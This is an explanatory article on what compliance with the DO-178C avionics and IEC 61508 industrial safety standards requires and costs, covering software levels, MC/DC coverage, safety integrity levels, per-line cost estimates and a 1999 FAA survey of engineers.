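# What DO-178 and IEC 61508 compliance costs, and why industry paid for it

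## What DO-178C and IEC 61508 ask a developer to do

DO-178C and IEC 61508 are technical standards for computer systems whose failure could injure or kill people. Committees of engineers wrote both by consensus. DO-178C covers software on civil aircraft. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant or the interlock that stops a machine when someone opens its guard. Both require a developer to deliver a working product and evidence that it works, and the more dangerous a failure would be, the more evidence they require. Most of the cost of compliance comes from producing that evidence.

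RTCA, a US non-profit standards body, published the first DO-178 in 1982, rewrote it completely in 1992 and updated that version in 2011 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current second edition of IEC 61508 in 2010, and voting on a third closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

### Levels and objectives in DO-178C

Engineers first assess the safety of the whole aircraft, a step that falls outside DO-178C. They work out the worst thing that could follow if a given piece of software misbehaved, and that effect determines its software level, from A (the most critical) to E. The level determines which objectives apply. An objective is a result the developer must show it has achieved, such as having tests for every high-level requirement. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the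 author of an item must verify it.

The counts of objectives below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools but has no obvious reason to distort the counts. The coverage column follows *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written by engineers from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins. It explains the 1992 version of the standard, whose coverage rules DO-178C kept.

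| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | With independence | Coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 71 | 33 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 69 | 21 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major: significant loss of margin or extra crew workload, possibly injuries | 62 | 8 | Statement |
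| D | Minor: slight loss of margin or inconvenience | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The number of objectives is a poor guide to the amount of work, because one objective may need a short review and another may need thousands of tests. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independence for twelve more, and one of the two additions is MC/DC, the most demanding of the three coverage measures. The count rises most from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the developer mainly has to show that the high-level requirements are right and that the finished program meets them. From Level C upward, the developer must also check the detailed design and the source code.

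DO-178C also describes activities that would satisfy each objective, but Holloway and Graydon point out that these are only suggestions, since an applicant may use others if the regulator agrees. The objectives are much less flexible. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European regulator EASA, says that an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce all the associated records, although it accepts other routes to approval in principle.

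### From plans to audits

A typical project begins with five written plans. In one, the developer explains to the regulator how it intends to earn approval. The others cover development, verification, configuration management (control of versions and changes) and quality assurance. The developer also writes its own standards for requirements, design and code, so that reviewers can check the work against them.

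The developer next writes high-level requirements for the software, based on the aircraft system's requirements. From these, the developer designs a software architecture and writes low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from. At each step, engineers tend to add requirements that the implementation needs but no higher requirement mentions. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the developer has to report them to the people assessing the aircraft's safety, who may find a hazard in them.

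For traceability, the developer records links from each system requirement through the design to the code and the tests, and back again. Following the links down shows whether the developer left anything out, and following them up shows whether the developer added anything that nobody asked for. The second check matters as much as the first, because a hidden extra function could cause harm in flight. A project may have thousands of requirements, and changing one means revisiting everything linked to it.

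People then review the requirements, design, code and tests against written criteria and record each review. When an objective requires independence, the reviewer cannot be the author. A software tool may replace the reviewer if the developer has first shown that the tool is trustworthy.

Testing starts from the requirements. For each requirement, the tester writes cases for normal operation and robustness cases for abnormal inputs and conditions. Requirements coverage analysis then checks that every requirement has adequate tests. After that, structural coverage analysis measures how much of the code those same tests exercised.

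If some code never ran during testing, the developer has to find out why. The tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may be dead, meaning that it traces to no requirement. The developer either removes dead code or supplies the missing requirement. The developer may not read the unexecuted lines and write a test just to run them because, as Hayhurst and colleagues explain, a tester who starts from the code tends to assume that what it does is correct, and can never discover a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

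Throughout this work, the firm's own quality assurance staff check that the engineers are following the plans. In the United States, the FAA delegates much of the outside review to designated engineering representatives, approved engineers who work in industry, sometimes for the manufacturer itself. They usually hold four reviews: one of the plans, one about midway through development, one about midway through verification, and one at the end. The standard lets developers do the work in any order, and even reconstruct missing requirements from existing code, as long as the evidence is complete when the regulator decides.

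### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

The three structural coverage measures require increasingly detailed testing of the program's logic. Statement coverage, which applies from Level C upward, means that the tests executed every statement at least once. Decision coverage, added at Level B, means that every decision, such as the expression in an "if" statement, came out both true and false. MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), added at Level A, means that the tests showed that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

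Take an invented rule for an airliner's thrust reversers, which must not deploy in the air. The software deploys them if

(A or B) and C

where A is "there is weight on the wheels", B is "the wheels are spinning" and C is "the pilot has pulled the lever". Three conditions give eight combinations.

| Test | A | B | C | Deploy? | Needed for MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes | |
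| 2 | true | true | false | no | |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes | ✓ |
| 4 | true | false | false | no | ✓ |
| 5 | false | true | true | yes | ✓ |
| 6 | false | true | false | no | |
| 7 | false | false | true | no | ✓ |
| 8 | false | false | false | no | |

Test 3 alone gives statement coverage, because the outcome is "yes" and the deploy instruction runs. Tests 3 and 4 together give decision coverage. But if the programmer forgot B and wrote "A and C", both tests would still pass.

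For each condition, MC/DC requires a pair of tests in which that condition changes, the others stay fixed and the outcome changes. Tests 3 and 7 do this for A, tests 5 and 7 for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 3 and 7 each belong to two pairs, so four tests are enough. Test 5 exposes the forgotten condition because the faulty program would block deployment.

Needing four tests instead of eight is a modest saving, but the saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. A decision with *n* independent inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, whereas MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a decision with 36 inputs. Testing every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC would need at least 37 tests.

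Decisions of that size are rare. The tutorial reproduces a count of the logical expressions in the Level A software of five airborne units from 1995. Of about 20,000 expressions, about 81% had one condition, and only two had 36 or more. An expression with one condition needs the same two tests for MC/DC as for decision coverage, so fewer than a fifth of the expressions needed additional test cases. The sample is small and old, and newer software may differ.

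MC/DC misses some errors. If the programmer had written "A or B, but not both", all four chosen tests would still pass, and the mistake would show only in test 1, with weight on the wheels and the wheels spinning. Those are the conditions of an ordinary landing, so anyone writing tests from the requirement would surely include them. This is why coverage must be measured on requirements-based tests and cannot replace them.

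### How IEC 61508 differs

IEC 61508 starts from a safety function, something a system must do to keep a risk acceptable. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the system must cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second. The developer also needs to know how reliably the system must do this, which the standard expresses as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The guide gives the blade guard SIL 2.

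Each SIL is a range of failure probability. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the average probability that it fails when called upon. University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives these ranges:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
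| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

If a chemical process would run out of control once in ten years without protection, a SIL 2 shutdown system would reduce that to once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. For functions that act often or continuously, the standard uses the probability of a dangerous failure per hour instead.

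Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* reproduces the standard's wording, which defines safety integrity as a probability of satisfactory performance and a SIL as one of four levels for specifying it. Popular summaries sometimes wrongly define the SILs by injuries, from minor harm at SIL 1 to many deaths at SIL 4, possibly through confusion with schemes like DO-178C's. Severity does matter earlier, when the developer decides which SIL a function needs, but so does how often the operator is exposed to the hazard. In the blade example, a failure might sever the operator's hand or only bruise it, and the operator might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. Two functions that guard against the same injury can therefore end up with different SILs.

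IEC 61508 also covers hardware. The blade guard's SIL applies to the switch, circuit, motor and brake together, and the developer has to account for parts that wear out or fail at random as well as for design mistakes. DO-178C covers only software, so a published IEC 61508 cost may include electronics and hardware analysis that no DO-178C figure contains.

Engineers can calculate the probability of random hardware failures from component failure rates, but software failures come from mistakes in the specification, design or code. According to the IEC's basic guide, programmable systems are also usually too complex for anyone to test all their possible behaviour. IEC 61508 therefore grades development techniques. For each SIL, its software tables mark methods as "recommended", "highly recommended" or, in some cases, "not recommended". *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From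 Those Recommended*, guidance hosted by the automation equipment maker Omron, explains that a developer can leave out even a highly recommended technique, but should record the reason during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. It also warns that the tables are not checklists that guarantee safe software. Two firms can therefore both comply at SIL 3 after doing rather different work, which makes an average cost per SIL harder to interpret than one per DO-178C level.

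The third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on the independence of the people who do safety assurance. Its scope will also address artificial intelligence as a class of software, but the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, and the standard otherwise refers to outside guidance (IEC, 2026).

### The added cost of compliance

A firm that had never heard of either standard would still write requirements for a flight computer, review the code and test it. The five plans and the version control that DO-178C calls for are, for the most part, things a well-run software company has anyway. The total cost of a certified program therefore says little about what the standard cost the firm. The relevant quantity is the added cost of compliance, the cost of meeting a standard beyond what the firm would have spent without it:

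added cost = cost with the standard − cost without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm spends $10 million on a Level A program, including $5 million on verification. Without DO-178C, it would have spent $3 million on verification and the same $5 million on everything else, so the standard added $2 million. Reporting the cost of the certified software as $10 million or the cost of verification as $5 million would be accurate, but treating those figures as the cost of the standard would overstate it by a factor of 5 or 2.5.

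The cost of a project without the standard is hard to estimate, because nobody builds the same flight computer twice, once under the standard and once without it. An estimate has to come from engineers' judgement of what they would have done otherwise, or from a comparison with a different project, which may mislead. Comparing a Level A program with a Level C one gives only the cost of moving between levels, since the Level C project already has to meet 62 objectives. Comparing it with ordinary commercial software includes costs that come from the danger of the product rather than from the standard, since a company making flight controls would presumably test more than one making spreadsheets even if no standard required it. The added cost can also be smaller than the total cost of the extra tasks if an early review catches an error that would have been expensive to repair after delivery.

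## Hours and dollars per line of avionics software

Avionics companies seldom publish what their software cost. In *Toyota's Expensive Software*, Ganssle (2014) calls the data "sparse and proprietary". Most of the public figures give the total cost of the software, so any estimate of the cost added by compliance has to start from those totals.

### A fly-by-wire project in Brazil

The fullest public record concerns flight control software that a Brazilian company, given the pseudonym Harpia, developed between June 2013 and December 2017. The aircraft is fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's controls send signals to a computer that moves the control surfaces. The software is therefore Level A. Harpia wrote the control laws and the code that manages failures, while an American supplier wrote the low-level software that runs the hardware. The project produced about 170,000 lines of code, met every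 DO-178C objective and took 270,560 hours of work. The team grew from 7 people during planning to 55 during verification.

270,560 hours ÷ 170,000 lines ≈ 1.6 hours per line

That is about five lines per eight-hour day. The programmers presumably wrote code much faster than this, since the hours also cover planning, requirements, reviews, tests and records. At an assumed $150 an hour for pay and overheads, the project would have cost about $40.6 million, or $239 a line. Brazilian engineers probably cost less than $150 an hour.

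Before the work began, Harpia's engineers estimated it with COCOMO II, a formula that predicts effort from a program's size and a set of ratings. The formula raises the size, in thousands of lines, to a power slightly above one, because large projects take disproportionately more work. It then multiplies the result by factors for matters such as complexity, documentation and the skill of the team. For an expected 140,000 lines, the engineers calculated

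2.94 × 140^1.1107 × 1.767 ≈ 1,257 person-months

and a schedule of 30.6 months. At 152 hours to the person-month, the actual effort was 1,780 person-months. The published error of 40% is roughly the gap as a share of the estimate. The formula printed with it divides by the actual effort instead, which gives 29%.

The arithmetic gives little support to the published explanation for the gap, which is that COCOMO II leaves out the extra activities DO-178C requires. With the actual 170,000 lines, the same formula gives about 1,560 person-months. The engineers also planned to finish in 85% of the normal time, but they applied the compression only to the schedule. COCOMO II adds 14% to the effort for that much compression, which brings the estimate to about 1,780, almost exactly the actual figure. The match is partly luck, since the ratings are subjective and the project took far longer than planned.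 Still, a general-purpose formula with high ratings for reliability and documentation seems to have predicted the effort for a Level A project quite well.

The figure of 1.6 hours per line has two weaknesses. Tools generated an unknown share of the code, and it is unclear whether the hours include the American supplier's work. The original estimate covered both companies' software, so if the 170,000 lines do too but the hours cover only Harpia's work, the true number of hours per line was higher.

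### Lines per day at each software level

The most widely repeated rates come from a 2009 report on certifying aircraft radios. E. Thomas of Rockwell Collins wrote it, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, put it on its website. Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, reproduces its ranges, which the report labels as industry experience:

- Level A: 3–12 lines per day
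- Level B: 8–20
- Level C: 15–40
- Level D: 25–64

Harpia's five lines per day fall within the Level A range, but this is weak confirmation because the top of the range is four times the bottom. The ranges describe work under the 1992 version of the standard, and outsiders can't check them. *What is the Development Effort?*, a guide from the Swiss engineering consultancy Solcept, points out that the report refers to "industry averages" without a source. Still, Rockwell Collins had no obvious reason to understate what its own products cost to certify.

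Several figures that look independent come from this report. Solcept's rule of thumb for Levels A and B, 400–2,500 hours per 1,000 lines, is the same data in other units. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks software mathematically, still gives 3–12 lines per day for Level A and adds a cost of about $100 per line. At $150 an hour, only a team writing 12 lines a day would get the cost that low, while a team writing three would spend $400 per line.

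Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues (2020), in *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process*, also compare their productivity with the report's figures. At the Technical University of Munich, they built a prototype system that lets a pilot disconnect the autopilot by hand. They modeled the software, used a tool to generate code from the models, and estimated their output at about 30 lines per person per day. They took 15 lines as the norm for Level C and concluded that they had halved the effort. But 15 is the bottom of the Level C range, and 30 is within it. The prototype also met only some of the objectives, and the estimate covers only the part built from models.

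A vendor of SCADE, another tool that generates avionics code from models, has given a much higher figure of 16 person-years for 10,000 lines at Level B. At 152 hours a month, that is 2.9 hours per line, or 2.7 lines per day. This is slower than the slowest Level A rate in the Eurocontrol report and nearly twice Harpia's figure per line, even though Harpia's software was more critical. A company selling a code generator benefits if hand-written code looks expensive, but the example's small size may also explain part of the difference. A project needs plans, standards and audits whether it has 10,000 lines or 170,000, and Solcept warns that documentation weighs more heavily on very small projects. The vendor may also have counted work that the Eurocontrol ranges leave out, such as defining the wider system.

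### Prices per line

Uchenick, in *Coverity*, a white paper for the tool vendor Synopsys, says that certification typically costs $25–$100 per line and that auditors' scrutiny can double this for the most critical code. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* attributes a figure of about $100 per line "in some cases" to Real-Time Innovations, which supplies communications software with ready-made certification evidence. Both companies sell products meant to reduce these costs, so they have little reason to give low figures.

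*Embedded Software Costs $15-$40 per line of code* (Koopman, 2010) gives that range for ordinary embedded software, the kind that runs inside machines, by dividing project cost by the number of lines written. The cost includes developers, testers, technical writers, first-level managers, tools and overheads, but not support after release. Koopman found that usually only regulated, safety-critical products justify spending much more than $40 a line. In 2015, Koopman raised the range to $25–$50. Koopman also reports that experienced teams can write solid "mission-critical" code, which matters to a business but threatens no lives, at up to 16 lines a day, which is about the Level B rate.

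Ganssle estimates that ordinary commercial code costs $20–$40 per line. Most people in the field guess that Level A costs about twice as much, so he doubles the upper figure to get $80 per line for the best avionics. He describes the Space Shuttle's software as the most expensive ever written, at about $1,000 per line.

Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* gives percentages instead of prices. His firm, AFuzion, sells training and advice on DO-178C. An earlier version of the paper, which drew on some 150 avionics programmes, put the cost of Level A 65% above that of Level E, according to Ganssle. The table below applies the 65% to Koopman's 2015 range for ordinary code to get a price, although the two baselines may differ.

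The conversions use an eight-hour day and $150 an hour. Where a source gives only a price, the hours and lines per day are inferred from it.

| Software | Published figure | Hours per line | Lines per day | Dollars per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A, Harpia | 270,560 hours for 170,000 lines | 1.6 | 5 | $239 |
| Level A, Eurocontrol report | 3–12 lines per day | 0.67–2.7 | 3–12 | $100–$400 |
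| Level B, Eurocontrol report | 8–20 lines per day | 0.4–1.0 | 8–20 | $60–$150 |
| Level C, Eurocontrol report | 15–40 lines per day | 0.2–0.53 | 15–40 | $30–$80 |
| Level D, Eurocontrol report | 25–64 lines per day | 0.13–0.32 | 25–64 | $19–$48 |
| Level B, SCADE vendor | 16 person-years per 10,000 lines | 2.9 | 2.7 | $438 |
| Part of Level C objectives, Dmitriev and colleagues | 30 lines per day | 0.27 | 30 | $40 |
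| Certification, typical, Uchenick | $25–$100 per line | 0.17–0.67 | 12–48 | $25–$100 |
| Certification, most critical code, Uchenick | Up to double | 0.33–1.3 | 6–24 | $50–$200 |
| Best avionics, Ganssle | $80 per line | 0.53 | 15 | $80 |
| Level A, Hilderman | 65% above Level E | 0.28–0.55 | 15–29 | $41–$83 |
| Mission-critical, Koopman | Up to 16 lines per day | 0.5 or more | Up to 16 | $75 or more |
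| Ordinary embedded, Koopman | $25–$50 per line | 0.17–0.33 | 24–48 | $25–$50 |

Some of the disagreement in the table comes from different hourly rates. Solcept converts Uchenick's prices at $50 an hour, so $100 represents two hours of work instead of 40 minutes. At that rate, Harpia's software would have cost $80 per line, the same as Ganssle's guess.

Koopman's figures point to a similarly low hourly rate. Koopman (2010), *only 10 lines of code per day really*, gives the normal pace outside safety-critical work as at least one line an hour, and perhaps three for a fast team that writes little documentation. If the slower pace goes with the $40 line and the faster with the $15 line, an hour cost $40–$45. At $150 an hour, ordinary code written at the same pace would cost $50–$150 per line, well above the last row of the table. Comparing Koopman's prices with Harpia's $239 therefore exaggerates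 the gap between ordinary and certified code. Harpia's figure in hours is 1.6 per line, compared with a third of an hour to one hour for ordinary work.

### The cost of moving up a level

Hilderman and the Eurocontrol report differ on how much each software level adds. The last column below compares the midpoints of the Eurocontrol ranges, calculated as geometric means, which give the same percentages whether the unit is lines per day or hours per line. The middle column shows a separate set of percentages from the same report, as quoted by Solcept, which is also the source for Hilderman's 10%.

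| Step | Hilderman | Eurocontrol report, percentages | Eurocontrol report, midpoints of ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | +35% | +54% | +63% |
| C to B | +10% | +43% | +94% |
| B to A | "quite minor" | | +111% |

By the midpoints, a line of Level A code takes more than six times as much work as a line of Level D. Hilderman would put the difference at perhaps one and a half times. The two methods in the Eurocontrol report also give different figures for the step from Level C to Level B, 43% and 94%.

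Hilderman argues that Level C is the expensive step because it brings in tests of the low-level requirements, statement coverage, and checks of the design and code against written standards. Proper tests of the low-level requirements already exercise 80–90% or more of the branches in the code, so the decision coverage required at Level B needs few new tests. Good firms also already have independent reviews and strict version control. A Level A system must be 100 times as reliable as a Level B system, but Hilderman says most of the improvement has to come from duplicated hardware, which makes the aircraft system more expensive without adding much to the cost of the software.

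The 1995 count of expressions in Level A software supports part of this, because MC/DC required no extra test cases for about four-fifths of them. But Level A also requires more independence, so a firm that doesn't already work that way has to find more reviewers. Hilderman's data come largely from gap analyses, in which a consultant spends two to four weeks comparing a client's existing process with the standard. This is a reasonable way to find missing tasks, but a poor substitute for the accounts of a finished project. A consultant who sells help with compliance also has an interest in making the cost look manageable.

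Much of the conflict probably arises because the two sources compare different things. Hilderman estimates how much more work a competent firm must do to take a given piece of software up a level, while the Eurocontrol ranges compare different pieces of software. A flight control program is likely to be more intricate than a program whose failure would cause only inconvenience, and its developer would test it more thoroughly even if DO-178C had a single level. The ranges would therefore differ even if the standard had no effect on cost. They also overlap, so a team writing ten lines a day could be working at Level A or Level B.

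Hilderman's small increases from level to level are therefore the better guide to what the standard itself adds, at least for a firm with good habits and tools. The Eurocontrol ranges are more useful for budgeting a new flight control program.

*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) proposes an experiment in which teams would verify existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to each level. One team would work to Level D, while another would work to Level C and then do the additional work for B and A. The experiment is meant to compare the defects found with the effort spent, but its records would also show the cost of each step for identical code. According to the paper, historical data from industry would be better, but such data are unlikely to exist, and companies are unlikely to release any.

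### What counts as a line

All the rates above depend on what the developer counts as a line. Koopman counts only lines that contain code and that the project wrote or substantially rewrote. Harpia's total was published without a counting rule. The table below uses invented proportions and the same 270,560 hours to show how much the counting rule could change the rate.

| Assumption about Harpia's code | Lines counted | Hours per line | Dollars per line |
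|---|---|---|---|
| Count as published | 170,000 | 1.6 | $239 |
| 30% of the lines are blank or comments, and the count leaves them out | 119,000 | 2.3 | $341 |
| Tools generated half the lines, and the count leaves them out | 85,000 | 3.2 | $477 |
| The count includes a further 50,000 lines reused from an older product | 220,000 | 1.2 | $184 |

The highest figure is more than two and a half times the lowest, although the project and its cost are the same. Generated code is the hardest to account for. A tool can produce thousands of lines from a model in seconds, and may use more lines than a programmer would for the same job. Counting those lines makes the team look fast, while excluding them attributes all the work on the models to the remaining lines. Reused code raises a similar problem. The Munich prototype's developers did not have to write its low-level software, which came from an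 existing flight control computer.

A reader of Koopman's 2010 post also objected that a programmer who studies a problem for a few days and solves it with less code looks less productive, despite having done better work. The reply on the blog was that such differences even out over tens of thousands of lines. That is plausible within one kind of software, but less so when comparing a flight control program with a cockpit display.

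Counting requirements avoids some of these problems. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compares two Level A projects. One followed the traditional sequence from requirements to testing, and the other used Scrum, which divides the work into short cycles. The Scrum project, with 28 people over seven months, needed 76% less effort per requirement. This is some of the newest project evidence, but without a line count it cannot go into the table of prices. Umer also proposed the method, requirements vary in size, and two projects are too few to separate the effect of Scrum from differences between the teams or the products.

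### From total cost to added cost

Harpia's $239 per line includes work that the company would have done without DO-178C. If the standard raises a project's cost by a fraction *p*, compliance accounts for *p* ÷ (1 + *p*) of the total. Estimates of *p* vary widely.

Hilderman says that DO-178C raises initial software engineering costs by 25–40% over those of good consumer or financial software. Hilderman's figures for individual levels give a larger increase of 55% at Level C, since Level D costs 15% more than that baseline and Level C costs 35% more than Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues cite the Eurocontrol report for an increase that can exceed 150% at Level C, over a similar baseline.

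Harpia's COCOMO II ratings give another rough guess at the effect of DO-178C. They multiplied the effort estimate by 1.26 for required reliability and by 1.23 for documentation, or 1.55 altogether. DO-178C probably accounts for less than the whole 55% increase, because any developer of flight controls would want high reliability.

| Assumed increase in cost | Source of the assumption | Added cost per line for Harpia |
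|---|---|---|
| 25–40% | Hilderman's overall range | $48–$68 |
| 55% | COCOMO II ratings for reliability and documentation | $85 |
| 65% | Ganssle, quoting Hilderman's earlier paper | $94 |
| 100% | Ganssle, common opinion | $119 |
| 150% | Eurocontrol report, for Level C | $143 |

For the whole project, the added cost runs from about $8 million to $24 million out of $40.6 million.

Evidence from manufacturers points towards the upper half of that range. Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, some of them engineers at Airbus Helicopters, report that qualification, the legally binding approval process for the NH90 helicopter's avionics software, accounts for most of the development effort and cost. According to Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?*, certification has cost Rockwell Collins more than product development for the first time. If all of that spending were additional,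 it would raise costs by more than 100%. But manufacturers may count as certification some tests they would have run anyway, and Rockwell Collins's costs include getting approval from several countries' regulators.

Wong, Demel and colleagues (2011) take the opposite view in *Safe Software*. They reviewed five safety standards, including the 1992 version of DO-178, and several projects, some of them far over budget. They argue that a firm with mature processes and suitable tools can meet strict safety requirements without necessarily paying more. The added cost for such a firm could fall below even Hilderman's range, because the firm would already be doing much of what the standard requires.

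## Which verification activities cost the most, and what firms would do anyway

Whether DO-178C added $48 or $143 to each line of Harpia's software depends on how much of the work Harpia would have done without it. In the winter of 1998–99, an FAA-sponsored team asked American avionics engineers a similar question about each activity. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports the answers. The survey covered the 1992 version of the standard, but the activities are still in the current one.

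### The 1999 survey

The FAA started the project after manufacturers complained that some parts of software approval cost a great deal and contributed little. There was no public list of the people who develop certified software, so the team could not draw a random sample. It looked for companies in workshop attendance lists, RTCA's membership lists and lists from FAA offices. Participating companies then registered their own qualified staff.

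Of the 416 people at more than 70 US companies who registered, 300 replied, and 292 replies were usable. About three-quarters of the respondents worked for suppliers of airborne equipment, and 65% had at least ten years' experience in aviation software. Because the respondents were commenting on their own regulator, a survey centre at the University of Virginia removed names and employers before passing on the answers.

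For each activity, the team asked how much time and money the respondent's company would spend on it if the standard did not require it.

| Activity | Called the cost "substantial" | Called it "somewhat" or "extremely" valuable | Firm would do the same or almost as much anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 67.5% | 47.5% | 24% |
| Independence | 47% | 82% | 58.5% |
| Traceability | 55% | 87% | 66% |
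| Quality assurance | 32% | 57–79% | 73% |

Only people with Level A experience answered the questions on MC/DC. Quality assurance has a range because respondents rated its three objectives separately.

MC/DC has the worst figures in every column. Another 7% of respondents called its cost "nearly prohibitive", 61% said their firm would do substantially less of it if it could, and 10% said their firm would do none. More than half the respondents also found traceability expensive, but two-thirds of the firms would have continued it anyway, probably because engineers use the links themselves. For example, 91% used them in regression analysis, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. An expensive activity can therefore add little to the cost of compliance if firms would do it anyway.

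### How much of the added cost was MC/DC?

The obvious inference is that most of the added cost lay in MC/DC. A rough calculation shows what this would require. Suppose that "substantially less" means half as much, and that "the same or almost as much" means no cut at all. Leaving out people who gave no answer, the average cut in spending would be

MC/DC: (0.61 × 50% + 0.10 × 100%) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 43%

Independence: (0.27 × 50% + 0.03 × 100%) ÷ 0.885 ≈ 19%

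On these assumptions, a firm would have to spend 2.3 times as much on independence as on MC/DC for independence to add more to the cost of compliance. That is possible but seems unlikely for a Level A project, given how the respondents rated the two costs.

The survey can't establish which activities cost the most, because nobody reported hours or dollars, and one engineer may have called "substantial" what another would call "small". The team also chose its activities from complaints people had made at two workshops, so the questionnaire had no section on writing low-level requirements, testing against them or reviewing code. Hilderman thinks this kind of work, which begins at Level C, is what makes the standard expensive. MC/DC adds nothing to the cost of software at Levels B, C and D, which don't require it.

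Some other answers also point to added cost outside MC/DC. Tool qualification means producing evidence that a software tool can be trusted to replace or reduce a required activity. Over 63% of the respondents with experience of it said that their firm would do substantially less of it or none, although it was cheaper than MC/DC and 60% called its cost small or negligible. Documents were another source of waste. Forty percent of respondents said they produced at least some data purely for certification, and 55% had been made to update documents late in a project when the changes had no effect on safety or maintenance. Work that nobody uses is purely an added cost, but the survey doesn't show how much of it there was.

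The respondents included 56 designated engineering representatives, whose role exists only because of the approval process, and many other people whose jobs involved meeting the standard. They had some reason to call the required activities valuable, but they also knew that the FAA was looking for ways to reduce costs, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the burden. The low score for MC/DC is more believable because it came from people with a stake in the process, but it is still based on employees' guesses in a single year about what their employers would do.

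Part of the cost may also have come from doing MC/DC badly. About a third of the Level A respondents said they tested for structural coverage independently of their requirements-based tests, although the intent of the standard is to measure coverage on those tests. Thirteen said they didn't perform MC/DC on either the source code or the compiled program. The team recommended a tutorial, which Hayhurst and others wrote two years later.

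On this evidence, MC/DC is the most likely candidate for the largest single added cost at Level A in 1999, but the survey does not show that it made up most of the added cost.

The favourable ratings deserve some suspicion too, because the 82% who valued independence were giving an opinion. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried independent verification and validation, in which a separate team usually checks the developers' work, on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar earlier projects on measures such as productivity and reliability. According to *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, the method improved neither the process nor the product. Four projects are too few to prove much, and DO-178C requires only a different person, not a different team, but this result was at least based on measurement.

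### What MC/DC finds

Among the Level A respondents, 12% said they never found errors through MC/DC, 59% rarely, 25% occasionally and 4% frequently. Of the 116 people who had found any, 21 said they had found safety-critical ones. Some of the 21 may have been describing the same errors, but their answers contradict the common industry view that MC/DC never finds anything that matters. One respondent said the errors were rare but the hardest to find.

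Counting the errors MC/DC finds may undervalue it. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes MC/DC as a measure of whether the requirements-based tests were thorough, and as support for the claim that the code contains no unintended functions. If the tests were already good, MC/DC should find little. A respondent to the survey also said that knowing about the requirement in advance had improved the design, a benefit that an error count would not include.

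The best public case study is *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000), which describes tests of the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. DO-178B did not apply to the program, which had about 6,000 lines of code, but a failure could have lost the satellite. Dupuy and Leveson first tested the program against its specification, then used coverage tools to find the logic those tests had missed and wrote more tests to cover it. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time.

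The extra work found real errors. One involved a variable that recorded whether the satellite's solar paddles had opened. It was originally 0 or 1, but the programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all open" became 15. Some of the code still compared the variable with 1, and so used the wrong inertia figures once the paddles had opened. The effect was too small to notice in the simulations. Another error would have crashed the program when it tried to handle a bad magnetometer reading.

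These results are better evidence for measuring structural coverage in general than for MC/DC in particular. Only 11% of the decisions in the program combined several conditions, so for the other 89% MC/DC was the same as decision coverage, which Level B already requires. Dupuy and Leveson found MC/DC not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, so most of the 40% would have been spent at Level B as well. Decision coverage could also have exposed the paddle error, and the problem they attribute to MC/DC alone would have caused no damage if left in the program. Their functional tests were also somewhat incomplete, since they never simulated errors on the data bus between the sensors and the computer. A DO-178C project's robustness tests would probably include some such errors, and might have caught part of what the coverage analysis revealed.

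The satellite study also suggests that some survey respondents may have had all of their structural coverage work in mind when they called MC/DC expensive, because the questionnaire had a section on MC/DC but none on statement or decision coverage. If so, dropping from MC/DC to decision coverage would have saved them much less than their answers imply.

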